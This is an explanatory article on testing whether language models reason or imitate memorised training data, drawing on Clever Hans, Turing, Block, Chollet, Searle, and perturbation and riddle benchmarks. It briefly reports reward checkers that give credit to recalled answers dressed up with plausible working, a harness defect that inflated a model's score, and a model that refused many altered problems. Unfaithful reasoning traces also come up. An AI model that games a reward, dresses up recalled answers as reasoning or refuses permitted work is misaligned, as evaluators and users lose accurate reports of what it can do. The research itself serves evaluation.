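# Situated tests for distinguishing imitation from independent reasoning in AI models

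## What imitation and independent reasoning mean, and why they are hard to tell apart

In a situated test, an AI model acts over many steps in an environment that responds to its actions. The environment may be an unfamiliar computer game, a simulated shop, a days-long software project or a room in which the model controls a robot. One use of such tests is to find out whether a model can work out an answer or only repeats what it picked up in training. Ordinary exams do not settle this, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned from much of the public internet, which also contains many exam questions and their solutions.

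Imitation means producing a response by reusing patterns from training data. Its narrowest form is memorisation, which means reproducing a specific training item almost exactly. Broader forms include adapting a familiar solution to new numbers. Independent reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that fit the problem and still work where no stored solution applies. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what else reasoning requires. The difference matters when people want to give a model a task that nobody has done before, because good results on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones.

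### How training rewards both

Training has two main stages. In the first, a program feeds the model a huge body of text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the amount of text at up to 36 trillion tokens for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose one line of the text is "17 × 24 = 408". A model can predict "408" because it has memorised the same line from elsewhere in the text, or because its weights have come to carry out multiplication. The training procedure favours both equally. Models can memorise very long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports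 recovering two whole books, nearly word for word, from a commercial model.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the successful kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests, then scores the attempt 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts this with a learned reward, where a second model trained on human preferences does the scoring and leaves more loopholes to exploit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that this kind of checker scores only the final answer and ignores the reasoning written before it. An attempt that recalls the correct answer and adds plausible working therefore also scores 1.

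Wu and colleagues tested how much models could recall of MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, by giving them only the first 60% of each problem's wording. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the wording exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer problem set, the Qwen model's scores fell to 0% and 2%. Nobody can reason out the answer to a question whose end is missing, so memory is the only good explanation for most of the Qwen model's correct MATH-500 answers. Training the same model with random rewards also raised its MATH-500 score, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards gave steady gains. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, attribute the gain from random rewards to training that switches the model to retrieving stored answers.

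Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also produce something new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds, by about 9% at 128 attempts in one comparison. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a way past this limit. Its method finds problems at the edge of the base model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The trained model's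 success rate within 256 attempts rose above the base model's. However, the new solution patterns came from the teacher, so the result does not show that the model would have found them alone.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) ruled out leaked answers by inventing 20,000 biographies. Their questions required chaining facts together, for example to find the occupation of an editor's business partner. A small model trained on worked examples scored 90% when the chain had a familiar form, even with new people in it, but 18% when the chain included a kind of relation absent from the training questions. Reinforcement learning helped with unfamiliar chains, but only when the model had first learned the component skills separately.

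### From recall to model building

Many cases fall between pure recall and reasoning from scratch. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, treats memorisation and generalisation as a spectrum, with the same model at different points on different tasks. A small sum can illustrate the main parts of this spectrum.

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 5,050. This answer is in many textbooks, usually with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, so a model can give it by exact recall without doing any arithmetic.

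If the problem is to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 137 instead of 1 to 100, the stored answer is wrong, but the solver can still use the stored method of multiplying the last number by the one after it and halving the result. A solver who gets 137 × 138 / 2 = 9,453 this way has adapted a known template.

Suppose the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137, which is 9,453, now has to leave out every multiple of 7. The 19 multiples up to 137 add up to 7 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 7 × 190 = 1,330, so the answer is 9,453 − 1,330 = 8,123. Each step is school arithmetic, but the solver has to notice that the template for summing consecutive numbers applies twice and that one result must be subtracted from the other. If it solves the problem without having seen that arrangement before, it has combined known methods in a new way.

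Finally, suppose the solver must add the numbers from 1 to 100 on an odd adding machine that has no manual. As the solver enters 1, 2, 3 and 4, the display shows 1, 3, 6 and 10, but after 5 it shows 2. The solver might reasonably guess that the display starts again from 0 whenever the total reaches 13, since 15 − 13 = 2. To check, the solver can clear the machine and enter 13, which should give 0, then clear it again and enter 100, which should give 9. If both predictions are right, the solver can work out the final display without pressing another key, because 5,050 divided by 13 leaves a remainder of 6. Some of this work is still reuse, since remainders are a familiar topic, but the solver also had to build a model of an unfamiliar situation, meaning an account of the machine's behavior that is good enough to predict what it will do next.

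How much reasoning a problem requires depends on what the solver has seen before. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has seen either 3 or 10,000 school mathematics questions of one type. The fourth question may still require reasoning, but the 10,001st may need only something like muscle memory. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of sums with gaps in them can treat the multiples of 7 as one more template.

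Experiments suggest that the steps do get harder in roughly this order. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen models on maths problems and tested them on three kinds of new problem. The first kind extended a practised problem, such as counting rectangles in a dodecagon after practising on an octagon. The second combined skills practised separately, such as finding the common factor of two polynomials after practising common factors and polynomials. The third needed a different idea because the practised method did not work. The models improved noticeably on the first kind, to a limited extent on the second and hardly at all on the third. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that practice on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, did not reliably help with chains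 of operations, while practice on chains helped with both. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found evidence of real recombination. Their models practised Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target, and then solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of steps absent from training. The models in these experiments were small by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what the largest systems can do.

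### The horse that could not add

The number 8,123 looks the same however a solver reached it. Psychologists ran into this problem in 1904 with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited the horse, and a commission of 13 people found no trickery. Oskar Pfungst, an assistant to the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then tested Hans more closely.

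*Clever Hans* describes Pfungst's plan to ask the horse questions that nobody present could answer. Success could then come only from thinking, while failure would mean that the horse depended on something in its surroundings, which Pfungst would have to find. In one series, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, and Hans had to add them without either man knowing the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated each sum knowing the result. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or a bad day could not explain the difference.

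Tests with large blinders then suggested that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after posing a problem and jerked their heads up slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps. The horse started tapping on the first movement and stopped on the second. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14 times if the questioner kept still until the fourteenth tap. Von Osten did not know he was giving any signal.

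An earlier test with smaller blinders nearly hid Hans's reliance on visual signs. In 39 of its 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had peeked, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as "not seen", which made it look as if Hans needed no visual signs.

A language model that imitates draws its answers mostly from its training data, which testers cannot take away. They look instead for problems that are unlikely to have been solved in that data. A design step that serves this purpose is called a novelty control. Generating new arithmetic problems is one example, and rewording old questions is a weaker one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found that indirect wording cut average accuracy by 7 percentage points. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026)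 tested models on positions that ranged from well known to novel. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' play fell to random level on positions where training offered little help.

### How much a pass is worth

A novelty control can make a passed test much stronger evidence of reasoning. In a hypothetical group of 100 models that reason and 100 that imitate, 80% of the reasoners and 70% of the imitators pass a test of familiar problems. Reasoners account for 80 of the 150 passes, so a pass raises the probability that a model reasons from 50% to only 53%. If a novelty control cuts the imitators' pass rate to 10% and leaves the reasoners' rate unchanged, reasoners account for 80 of the 90 passes, and a pass raises the probability to 89%.

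The odds after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the reasoner's pass rate divided by the imitator's. This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, in the first case and 80/10, or 8, in the second. All the rates are invented. The table adds two less tidy cases.

| Test | Reasoner passes | Imitator passes | Probability of reasoning after a pass |
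|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Novelty control that leaks | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Good novelty control | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Good control, but the test is also harder | 40% | 10% | 80% |

A high score adds little if an imitator would have scored nearly as high. Asking more familiar questions helps much only if the passes are independent. Sixteen independent passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 each are about as strong evidence as one pass with a ratio of 8, but if one leaked file supplied all the answers, the sixteenth pass adds almost nothing to the first. The conclusion also depends on how likely reasoning seemed beforehand. Someone who gave it a 10% chance should still put it a little below 50% after a pass on the well-controlled test.

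Testers have to estimate the imitator's pass rate, and the estimate is often unreliable for a model trained on trillions of tokens. The calculation also assumes that a model either imitates or reasons independently, although a real model may recall one step of a solution and work out the next.

### What acting adds, and what it costs

A question-and-answer test gives the model all the information at once and collects one reply. In a situated test, the model works as an agent, repeatedly acting and observing the result. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* defines an agent, in its simplest form, as a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what information it receives, what it retains between steps and what actions it can take. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records everything the model wrote and did, from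 the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the booking exists in the database.

A task's horizon is its length, which He and colleagues count in successive uses of a skill. Other researchers count actions, simulated time or the hours a skilled person would need. Small errors matter more over a long horizon, because one early mistake can corrupt everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair a mistake, completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time.

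An agent may also have to gather its own information, as the solver did with the adding machine, and its choice of what to try is evidence that a written answer does not provide. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences, and the environment may respond differently to each one, so a model is unlikely to have memorised a complete run from training. This variety is much less of an obstacle to adapting templates, because a model can make a lot of progress in a new game with general habits from old ones, such as collecting keys and trying doors.

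Situated tests are harder to control than Pfungst's experiments, in which he could repeat a sum within moments and change one thing. Two runs of a situated test diverge after the first different action, so two models may never face the same problem, and long runs are expensive to repeat. Feedback can also give the answer away. A game that flashes whenever the player nears the exit cues the player much as von Osten's head movements cued the horse.

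Defects in the harness can also distort results. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post from Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes a newer model that seemed to beat an older one at a database task. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

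## Competing accounts of what counts as reasoning

People who agree that a test score is accurate can still disagree about whether it shows reasoning, because they may mean different things by the word. Some judge a system by its behaviour alone, while others want to know what process produced the behaviour, how much training it took, or whether the system's words connect to anything in the world. Still others doubt that "real" reasoning means anything beyond what observers can detect. Much of the classic writing is about thinking, intelligence or understanding rather than reasoning itself. These ideas overlap, but an argument that a machine understands nothing does not necessarily show that it cannot reason.

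### Behaviour under questioning

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and it does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the game, so he treated passing as sufficient evidence of thinking but not as necessary.

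Turing had a reply to the charge of mere imitation. Examiners already use spoken questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, a poet has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day, and an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The poet answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question builds on the previous answer, so prepared answers soon become inadequate. A situated test works similarly, with the environment's responses in place of the examiner's questions.

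Human judges are a weak point in tests of machine intelligence because they can mistake imitation for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block recalls a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

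Language models have now passed some versions of the imitation game. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), cites one experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and another in which GPT-4.5 passed the three-party version. He complains that some people who had treated the game as a meaningful threshold then called it a test of deception or fluency. Still, these passes are limited evidence of reasoning, because a model can pick up short, casual conversation from its training text, so an imitator would also pass often. Long questioning on an unfamiliar subject would be much better evidence.

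### The process behind the answer

Block thought that no amount of questioning could establish that a machine is intelligent. He took the strongest form of the behavioural view, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and supposed that someone could define "sensibly" without relying on judges. He then described a machine that has this capacity but is not intelligent.

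A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In principle, a very large team could list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps choosing the replies by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that start with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

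Block's imagined machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it counts as intelligent on the behavioural view. But it only looks up replies that its programmers thought of in advance, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block rules out only certain kinds of processing, so a machine does not have to think the way people do to count as intelligent. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like humans but had a very different psychology. He also denies that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning, and uses the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Anyone who learned this would stop thinking of him as a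 genius, so people already accept that a good performance can mislead.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If we guess that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, and that an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence that would count a mindless machine as intelligent is wrong whether or not the machine could be built.

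That reply works against a definition, but testers deal with machines that exist. Gilestro argues that any system that could be built and that passes a rigorous enough test must be doing something more interesting than lookup. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to at least 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model cannot contain all that text, although it can still memorise particular passages. However, Block also suggested a more practical machine, with a fairly small set of stored conversations and tricks like Weizenbaum's. This is closer to how a language model might imitate, and the argument from size does not rule it out.

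The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the behavioural view to require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without the explosive growth in computation that comes from searching through every possibility. Block answered that this gives up the behavioural view, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He admitted that he could not say much about what kind of processing intelligence requires.

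Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from memorisation and from what they call comprehension, a broader form of imitation that relies on learned associations and still works when a question is reworded. Naming the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof requires memory, because nobody could derive the name "appeal to ignorance" from the question. Answering "populated areas" when asked where Sammy should go to find people requires only an association.

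They define reasoning as a search for a connection between what is given and what the question asks, by way of intermediate ideas. Both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. In one of their examples, a report that a special education programme helped children aged 3 to 5 leads someone to conclude that all children should have a similar programme. The solver has to find the flaw, and the correct answer is that many of the children had previously received another education, unknown to the investigators, so the programme may not explain their success. To find this answer, the solver has to work out what the conclusion assumes and check each option against it.

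A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot carry out an arbitrarily long search before writing one. If it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can continue the search for as long as the problem requires. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want testers to examine the written steps, or trace, as well as the answer, checking whether the steps are correct (validity) and whether the model relied on them (faithfulness).

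A tester can measure validity as the share of correct steps or the share of solutions with no incorrect step. If two ten-step solutions contain one wrong step between them, the first measure gives 95% and the second 50%. To check faithfulness, the tester changes a step and sees whether the answer changes to match. For example, a model might sum the numbers from 1 to 137, excluding multiples of 7, by subtracting 1,330 from 9,453. If the tester changes 1,330 to 1,340, a model that relies on its written steps should answer 8,113 instead of 8,123.

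Critics object that a model may write its explanation to justify an answer it reached another way. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this happens, and treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve. A different weakness is that their definition is very broad. They list looking up a file as an example of search, and Block's machine also searches when it scans its tapes until it finds a match. To exclude the machine, they need the requirement that the steps connect ideas, which is harder to check. A model can also learn to write correct, faithful steps for a familiar type of problem, so tests that examine the process still need novelty controls.

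### How much learning it took

The AI researcher François Chollet was concerned that developers can make a system very good at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, even if it can't handle anything new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on this definition, takes artificial general intelligence to mean a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

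The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), the information it received while learning (its experience), and how far the test goes beyond what it practised (the generalisation difficulty). Leaving out some weighting terms, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty relative to the amount of information in a solution, which he defines as the length of the shortest program that would produce that solution.

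In an invented example, programs A and B both learn an unfamiliar board game well enough to choose a good move 80% of the time. The practice games cover half of what a good player needs, so the difficulty is 0.5. A has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, while B has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5. The score is skill times difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience, so A scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.0 and B scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5. A is twice as intelligent by this measure, although they play equally well. If more practice raises B's skill to 90% and its experience to 0.6, its score stays at 0.5. If the practice games cover everything the test requires, the difficulty and the score are both 0, even if B plays perfectly.

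Pure memorisation therefore gets no credit, and the best evidence is quick learning on tasks that the developers did not foresee. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, applies this idea to interactive tests. However, nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a language model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program and companies often keep their training data secret. Testers have to approximate it by setting new tasks, allowing little practice and comparing the results with people's.

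*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Efficient learning is even further from reasoning than from intelligence. A student who takes ten years to learn geometry and then proves a new theorem has learned slowly but has still reasoned.

### Connection to the world

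In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules for matching symbols to symbols and sends back answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle argued that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. The argument sets no limit on how sophisticated the rulebook can be, so it covers far more than lookup tables.

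According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese, and the person is only a part of it. Gilestro compares the person to a neuron, which doesn't understand language even though the brain it belongs to does. Searle had already answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the person now hosts a second system, which understands Chinese even though the person does not. No test score can settle this disagreement, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect.

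The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the question of how symbols get their meaning into a problem engineers could work on. He compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown characters. His solution was to connect some of the symbols to things by sensing and acting on those things. Harnad's Total Turing Test therefore requires a robot that can do everything a person can do, both in conversation and in the physical world. Tests of models that control robots are a small step toward it.

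In principle, the lookup problem applies to robots too. Block pointed out that senses with limited resolution can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so an unimaginably large table could control a robot. Harnad accepted that passing the total test would not prove that the robot had a mind.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but then the other person, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to anything, so it has no useful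 advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which depends on a link to something outside language.

One reply is that a chatbot has far more to go on than the octopus, including much text about bears, sticks and weapons. Text also carries information about how the world is arranged, and a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal record of the board. Many newer models also learn from images, so they do not fit the thought experiment. Bender and Koller could answer that giving good advice about bears still does not link the word "bear" to actual bears.

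Grounding in the physical world hardly matters for many problems. Nwadike and colleagues note that mathematics, logic and many puzzles have explicit rules, and argue that people who require a model of the physical world for reasoning confuse the information a system has with the computation it performs. A solver can leave out the multiples of 7 without having touched seven objects. Grounding matters much more when someone uses a written test to predict how a system will handle physical objects.

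### When "real" reasoning makes no difference

Gilestro argues that people who say a system only mimics intelligence must mean that it lacks some property that a truly intelligent system has. He considers that property legitimate only if it makes a difference to what people observe or to how they explain it. Nobody can see dark matter, but physicists have a reason to believe in it because its gravity bends light. If a model with "real understanding" would have the same behavior and internal workings as a model without it, any observation would be equally likely from either model, so no observation could tell them apart.

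Gilestro therefore challenges sceptics to name a test that someone could run, that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal, and that they will not change after seeing the result. He thinks the philosopher Luciano Floridi fails this challenge. Floridi holds that intelligence requires engagement with meaning and that language models process only the form of text. Together, these premises imply that the models lack intelligence, whatever they do. Gilestro would withdraw the criticism if Floridi's side described a finding that could show a model engaging with meaning.

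The argument works well against claims that nothing could refute, but most accusations of imitation can be tested. Someone who says that a model has memorised its answers can predict that it will fail on new problems, and Bender and Koller predicted a particular failure. Gilestro accepts such claims as ordinary science and regards checks for contamination as legitimate. He objects only to people who dismiss every result because the model had training data. His argument also depends on defining intelligence functionally, as the capacity to achieve goals across many environments, particularly new ones. Searle could reply that understanding is something different, which people know from their own case.

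### Would people pass the same standard?

Some sceptics accept that models combine learned methods in new ways but say that this is still only imitation. A student who adds the numbers from 1 to 137, leaving out the multiples of 7, also relies on teachers for the formula, the idea of a multiple and the rules of subtraction. If the student's solution is imitation, so is nearly all of mathematics, since mathematicians learn their notation and techniques from other people. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Nobody meets the sceptics' standard, so it cannot distinguish reasoning from imitation.

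A more reasonable standard is whether the speaker put the parts of an answer together. People sometimes fail it, such as when a student recites a proof but cannot answer a simple question about it. If Block's machine makes a pun, someone on the team that built it had already thought of that pun for that conversation. Block would say that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems shows its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

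Biologists make a similar distinction when they study animals. In an experiment that Gilestro describes, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When the observers were tested alone, they rolled the closest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one farther away. They had learned from the other bee's example without copying it exactly.

The same rule can still classify a person and a model differently because they have seen different things. A person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 300,000 years to read as much text as some Qwen models trained on, so a combination that is new to a student may be familiar to a model. The model's greater experience would also count against it under Chollet's measure, although people have priors from evolution that nobody knows how to measure. Recombination should count as reasoning when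 the solver had not seen the combination before and chose it because it fitted the problem.

| Account | Observations that count for reasoning | Observations that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Sensible answers to long and unpredictable questioning | Answers that fall apart after a few follow-up questions |
| Process | Correct steps, with an answer that changes when a tester changes a step | A stored answer, or written steps that have no effect on the answer |
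| Efficiency | Quick learning of a task that the developers did not foresee | Skill that appears only after heavy practice on very similar tasks |
| Grounding (Harnad, Bender and Koller) | Words that guide successful action on the things they refer to | Fluent talk about objects, with failure when the system has to use them |
| Grounding (Searle, on understanding) | Causal powers like those of a brain; behaviour is never enough | Evidence that the system only manipulates symbols by rules |
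| Deflationary | Success on new problems, supported by evidence about internal mechanisms | Failures that imitation predicts, or mechanisms that only look up answers |

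## Experiments that change a familiar problem

Pfungst repeated the same kind of sum while changing what the questioner knew, and so found out how Clever Hans got his answers. Similarly, researchers take a problem that a language model solves, change one thing about it and compare the two answers. These matched-pair experiments don't require access to the training data or the model's internals. Most use single questions instead of an environment in which the model acts.

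### Two kinds of change

Suppose a tester asks a model for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the model correctly answers 5,050. The tester could make a harmless change, which keeps the answer the same, by asking for the total of the house numbers on a street where they run from 1 to 100. The tester could also make a meaningful change, which gives the problem a new answer, by leaving out the multiples of 7. Those add up to 735, so the answer becomes 4,315.

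A model that relies on recall can fail in two ways. If it needs nearly the exact wording, it fails on the street version of the problem, although the sum is no harder. If it recalls the answer from a general resemblance, it gets the street version right but also wrongly answers 5,050 when the question leaves out the multiples of 7.

| How the model answers | House numbers from 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 without multiples of 7 |
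|---|---|---|
| Recall that needs the exact wording | Fails or guesses | Fails or guesses |
| Recall from a resemblance | 5,050 | 5,050 (wrong) |
| Familiar template | 5,050 | 5,050 (wrong) or a poor adjustment |
| Working it out | 5,050 | 4,315 |
| Working it out but overlooking the condition | 5,050 | 5,050 (wrong) |

After a meaningful change, the most informative mistake is to repeat the old answer, because an error in the subtraction would give a different number. However, a solver who reasons well but overlooks the new condition also answers 5,050. After a harmless change, a right answer rules out memorisation but little else, because a solver can apply a template just as well to houses.

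Testers learn more if they compare the results pair by pair. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, each in an original and a changed version. It solves both versions of 70 problems, neither version of 5, only the original of 22, and only the changed version of 3. Its score falls from 92% to 73%, but only the 25 pairs with different results help show whether the change made a difference. If it made none, these pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 3 would occur in about one in 6,400 experiments.

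### Changed rules and rewritten school problems

In the influential paper *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models 11 counterfactual tasks, each a familiar activity with one rule changed. Models had to add in base 9, for example, or write programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In base 9, 27 + 35 = 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine, which is carried, with three left over. A model that answers 62 has added in base 10. GPT-4, then the leading model, usually did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the normal ones. This suggests that it had learned something general about these activities, but that its skill was partly tied to the usual conditions.

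A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites problems from GSM8K, a public set of school maths questions. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each one 50 times. *Reason from Future* (2025) explains that two further sets add one or two conditions to each problem. Accuracy fell on all three sets. The extra conditions also make the problems longer, so the fall on those two sets could simply reflect difficulty.

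Mirzadeh and colleagues found their largest drop in accuracy, up to 65%, after adding a single clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In a problem about picking kiwis, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. This error suggests a habit of using every number in a question.

Many later models cope much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems and found that adding distracting information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered harder problems, from the American school mathematics competition AIME, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for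 Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with downloadable weights lost far more, and some, such as Qwen3, scored 0% on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, so the drop is weak evidence about its reasoning.

More skilful edits can still lower the accuracy of leading models. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes edits, written with expert knowledge of olympiad-style problems, that exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions without changing the answer. It gives examples in which frontier models lost accuracy, but because these were selected, they don't show how often such edits work. Having the model write code does not remove the weakness either. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic had the model turn each problem into a program. A likely reason is that when a model misreads a problem,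 the program computes the wrong thing without raising an error.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so the cowboy just left the next day. They made 30 such pairs, each with a genuine riddle from the internet and a look-alike with a literal answer.

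Nine models each answered every problem ten times. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes, and all nine did worse on the look-alikes. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to look-alikes, the model had applied a trick that the question did not need.

To check for memorisation, the researchers adapted the recall test from the MATH-500 study and gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle.

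| Model | Genuine riddles solved | Look-alikes solved | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
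| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. An increase of one standard deviation in recall went with 43% higher odds of success on the original and 24% lower odds on the look-alike. This is strong evidence that recall caused some of the errors. If the look-alikes were merely confusing, it is not obvious why a model would do worse on them when it remembered the original better.

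A model could remember a riddle and still avoid the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 remembered the same number of riddles, but Gemini usually answered correctly when the trick was removed. More capable models than these two were available by late 2026, and none of the nine models tested used an extended reasoning mode.

### Misreading, ambiguity and habit

A model that can reason may still fail a changed problem because it misread the question, because the question was ambiguous, or because it answered out of habit instead of working out the answer. People make such mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

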